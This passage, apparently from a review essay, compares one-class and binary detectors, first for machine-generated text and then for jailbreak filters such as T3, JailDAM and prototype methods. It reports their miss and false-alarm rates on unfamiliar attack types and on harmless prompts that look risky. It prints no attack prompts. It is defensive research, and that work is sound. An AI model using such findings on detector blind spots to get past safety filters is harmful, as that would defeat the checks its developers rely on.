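| Deep SVDD | 0.983 | 8.9% | 10.2% | 25.8% |
| HRN | 0.970 | 4.4% | 12.0% | 30.9% |
| Energy margin | 0.976 | 12.3% | 8.3% | 38.1% |

New domains made little difference to Deep SVDD, but new language models nearly tripled its FPR95. This would be expected when the enclosed class is machine-generated text, because unfamiliar human writing still belongs outside the region, while text from a new language model belongs inside it but may fall outside.

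The paper doesn't report how the plain binary classifier performed on new domains or models. Its evidence that binary classification generalises badly therefore comes mainly from DeTeCtive, which differs from a plain classifier in more than its loss. The results for some of the other baselines are also uncertain. Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on labelled texts, has an AUROC on DeepFake of 0.617 in the paper's table but 0.881 in its text.

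### How much of the gain comes from the objective

The contrastive loss uses human texts as negative examples, so the full method learns from both classes. Zeng and colleagues also trained with each part alone. The contrastive loss alone had an AUROC of 0.886 and an FPR95 of 76.1%, almost the same as the binary classifier's. Deep SVDD alone had an AUROC of 0.937 and an FPR95 of 33.7%. It therefore achieved about half of the full method's AUROC gain over the binary classifier, but the results were best with both parts.

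Deep SVDD alone uses only machine texts to train the encoder, so its win over a classifier trained on both classes is notable. But the classifier may have been weak, since an AUROC of 0.890 is low for a test on familiar domains and models with 332,000 training texts available. Ruff and colleagues found with images that a baseline can score far lower in one paper than in another.

The other two objectives are harder to judge, because their encoders started from DeTeCtive's weights and had already learned from human and machine texts.

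In a cleaner test of the choice of class, Zeng and colleagues trained Deep SVDD without the contrastive loss, once enclosing machine text and once enclosing human text. Enclosing machine text gave an AUROC of 0.938 and an FPR95 of 33.7%, while enclosing human text gave 0.696 and 79.1%. The data and the objective were the same, so the difference supports enclosing machine text on this benchmark, independently of the comparison with binary classifiers.

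Benchmarks can also make machine text look more uniform than it is. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten sets of scientific documents in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. On the three sets from arXiv, a logistic regression on 27 superficial features beat every detector they tested. The strongest clue was that the human texts kept the line breaks of the original PDF files, while each machine text was a single block. When they changed only the line breaks in machine-written abstracts, a public detector reversed 20% to 27% of its correct decisions.

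RAID contains arXiv abstracts too, so formatting may have helped detectors on that dataset. Formatting could also explain some perfect scores. After training on RAID, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 1.000 on news summaries by GPT-4o, a model absent from its training data, but only 0.932 on RAID's own newer models.

Later evidence is more favourable to binary classification. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on a network's internal representations of human and machine texts. They found that a flat boundary in a low-dimensional space could separate the two classes. In comparisons with 16 other methods across four benchmarks, the classifiers outperformed a wide range of detectors and needed far fewer examples. The researchers acknowledge that many supervised detectors get worse on unfamiliar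 text, but good features seem to reduce this problem without a one-class objective.

### Whether machine text stays narrow

Each new language model could widen the class that the detector has to enclose, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that the widening may be limited. It collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, and the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

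*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper collected no human answers and compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look less alike. Answers to the same prompt share a subject even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the similarity threshold that the earlier paper had treated as convergence. The critique also found that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's answers more varied, so the spread of machine text depends partly on how people use the models. The critique does not settle whether the uniformity is real.

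In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 models with downloadable weights and compared the answers with about three human answers to each prompt. The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 for different models and 0.657 for different people.

Adding models widened the machine class, but it stayed narrower than human writing in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which some of the smaller models produced incoherent text. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the comparison within a single model, but Davey and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between different models with the shortened answers.

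Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DMHM*, respond to the idea of treating human text as the outliers by objecting that machine text is not one homogeneous distribution. Text from weaker models forms distinct clusters that are easy to detect, while text from stronger models overlaps considerably with human writing. The researchers still enclose machine text, but with a distance measure that adapts to the local shape and density of the data, so that a single sphere doesn't have to fit every model.

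Overlap can also occur within a text. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, point out that even a machine-written text may contain passages a person could have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". If a share α of its sentences follow the human distribution and the sentences are independent, the text length needed by the best possible detector grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − α)². This factor is four when half of the sentences are human-like. Their method repeatedly removes passages that the detector confidently classifies as human-like, then retrains the detector on the rest.

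Both replies concern how well the classes separate. If strong models come to write like an ordinary person, their text may still vary little but fall in the middle of the range of human writing. A detector that encloses either class would then have to label ordinary human prose as machine-written or miss the models' text.

### When neither class is narrow

A jailbreak attempt is a prompt intended to make a language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A filter can screen prompts before the model answers. Both classes of prompt are diverse, since attackers keep inventing new kinds of attempt, and harmless prompts include recipes, legal questions, computer code and medical images. A filter that encloses the harmless prompts and flags everything else may catch new kinds of attempt, but it will also refuse many legitimate users whose prompts are unfamiliar.

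In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue for enclosing harmless prompts. They trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 harmless instructions and no harmful ones. T3 measures where a prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours in the representations of three text encoders, and fits a density model or a one-class SVM to these measurements.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful inputs, the one-class SVM version of T3 wrongly flagged only 2.0% of harmless prompts when the harmful inputs were offensive tweets from the OffensEval collection. On six collections of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, the figure ranged from 17% to 88%. The tweets may have been easier to detect partly because they don't look like instructions, whereas a harmful request can look very much like a harmless one.

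The harmless test prompts in these experiments came from the same three collections as the training prompts, so the experiments barely test performance on unfamiliar harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusals using harmless prompts that look risky, the same version of T3 wrongly flagged 25% of the prompts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier trained on labelled examples, flagged 15% of them, although it did much worse than T3 on most of the other tests.

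In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) tested JailDAM on unfamiliar harmless inputs. JailDAM is a detector trained only on harmless inputs to models that accept both images and text. In its original test, it had an AUROC of 0.913, and 95% of its flags were correct. Adding harmless inputs from new domains, such as questions about medical images, lowered the AUROC to 0.706 and the share of correct flags to 57%. JailDAM still caught 95% of the attacks, so almost all of its errors were false alarms.

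### Training on both classes

Hua and colleagues frame jailbreak detection as an OoD problem but train on both harmless and malicious inputs. In their detectors, a small network compresses the protected model's internal signals, taken just before the model starts to answer, into 256 numbers that separate the two classes. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless examples minus the distance to the nearest malicious ones.

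They note that this score approximates a log density ratio, which is also what a binary discriminator learns. The method is therefore much closer to binary classification than to one-class detection. An unfamiliar input far from both classes doesn't automatically count as an attack, because the two distances partly cancel.

Their comparison of two versions of JailDAM gives the clearest evidence for using both classes. The original trains an autoencoder on harmless inputs and flags any input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The second version adds an autoencoder trained on malicious inputs and scores each input by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. With the same input features, the AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 on a test with an attack type absent from training. Using the protected model's internal signals raised it further, to 0.986 for the better of their two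 detectors.

An ordinary binary classifier can also recognise new types of attack. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to separate jailbreak attempts from genuine prompts, leaving one type of attempt out of the training data each time. On the five types left out, the AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00, and the classifier missed 0% to 8% of attempts.

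The types were less new to the classifier than this suggests. Three of the five belonged to one broader group, so when one of them was left out, the classifier had still trained on similar types, and it caught all or nearly all of the left-out examples. It most often missed examples of the type least like the others. Another classifier had assigned many of the type labels, with just over 80% accuracy, so some examples of a left-out type probably remained in the training data.

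*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) compared a linear classifier with a distance-based method on the same encoder. The distance-based method clusters the harmful and harmless examples separately, uses the cluster centres as prototypes, and scores a prompt by its distance to the nearest prototype of each class. On two benchmarks of prompts, it reached 94.1% and 95.2% accuracy, each 0.3 percentage points below the linear classifier. On a third benchmark, of questions with answers, it was 1.8 points below.

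They then tested each detector on datasets it had not been trained on, in 12 combinations. The prototypes were on average 1.59 points more accurate than the classifier. The table shows the errors in the three studies. Rows from different studies are not directly comparable because the test data and thresholds differ.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Attacks or harmful inputs missed | False alarms |
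|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Hawkins and colleagues | both classes | new attack types | 0–8% | not given |
| JailDAM, original | harmless only | new attack type | 29.4% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM, two autoencoders | both classes | new attack type | 6.6% | 24.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, Hua and colleagues | both classes | new attack type | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| Linear classifier, Qiu and Li | both classes | new datasets | 16.7% | 47.3% |
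| Prototypes, Qiu and Li | both classes | new datasets | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Even the nearest-neighbour detector's 10.1% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were attacks, it would raise about 94 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. Hua and colleagues suggest setting a stricter threshold when the detector is deployed, but a stricter threshold would also miss more attacks. Training on both classes did not remove the need for examples of new kinds of attack, since their detectors failed on a separate collection of multi-turn attacks until the training data included five to ten examples from it.

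The prototypes' advantage on new datasets may come more from the threshold than from the method. They raised fewer false alarms than the linear classifier but missed more harmful inputs, and their average AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was only 0.0055 higher. Recalibrating the classifier on some harmless prompts from the new source might have produced most of the same improvement.
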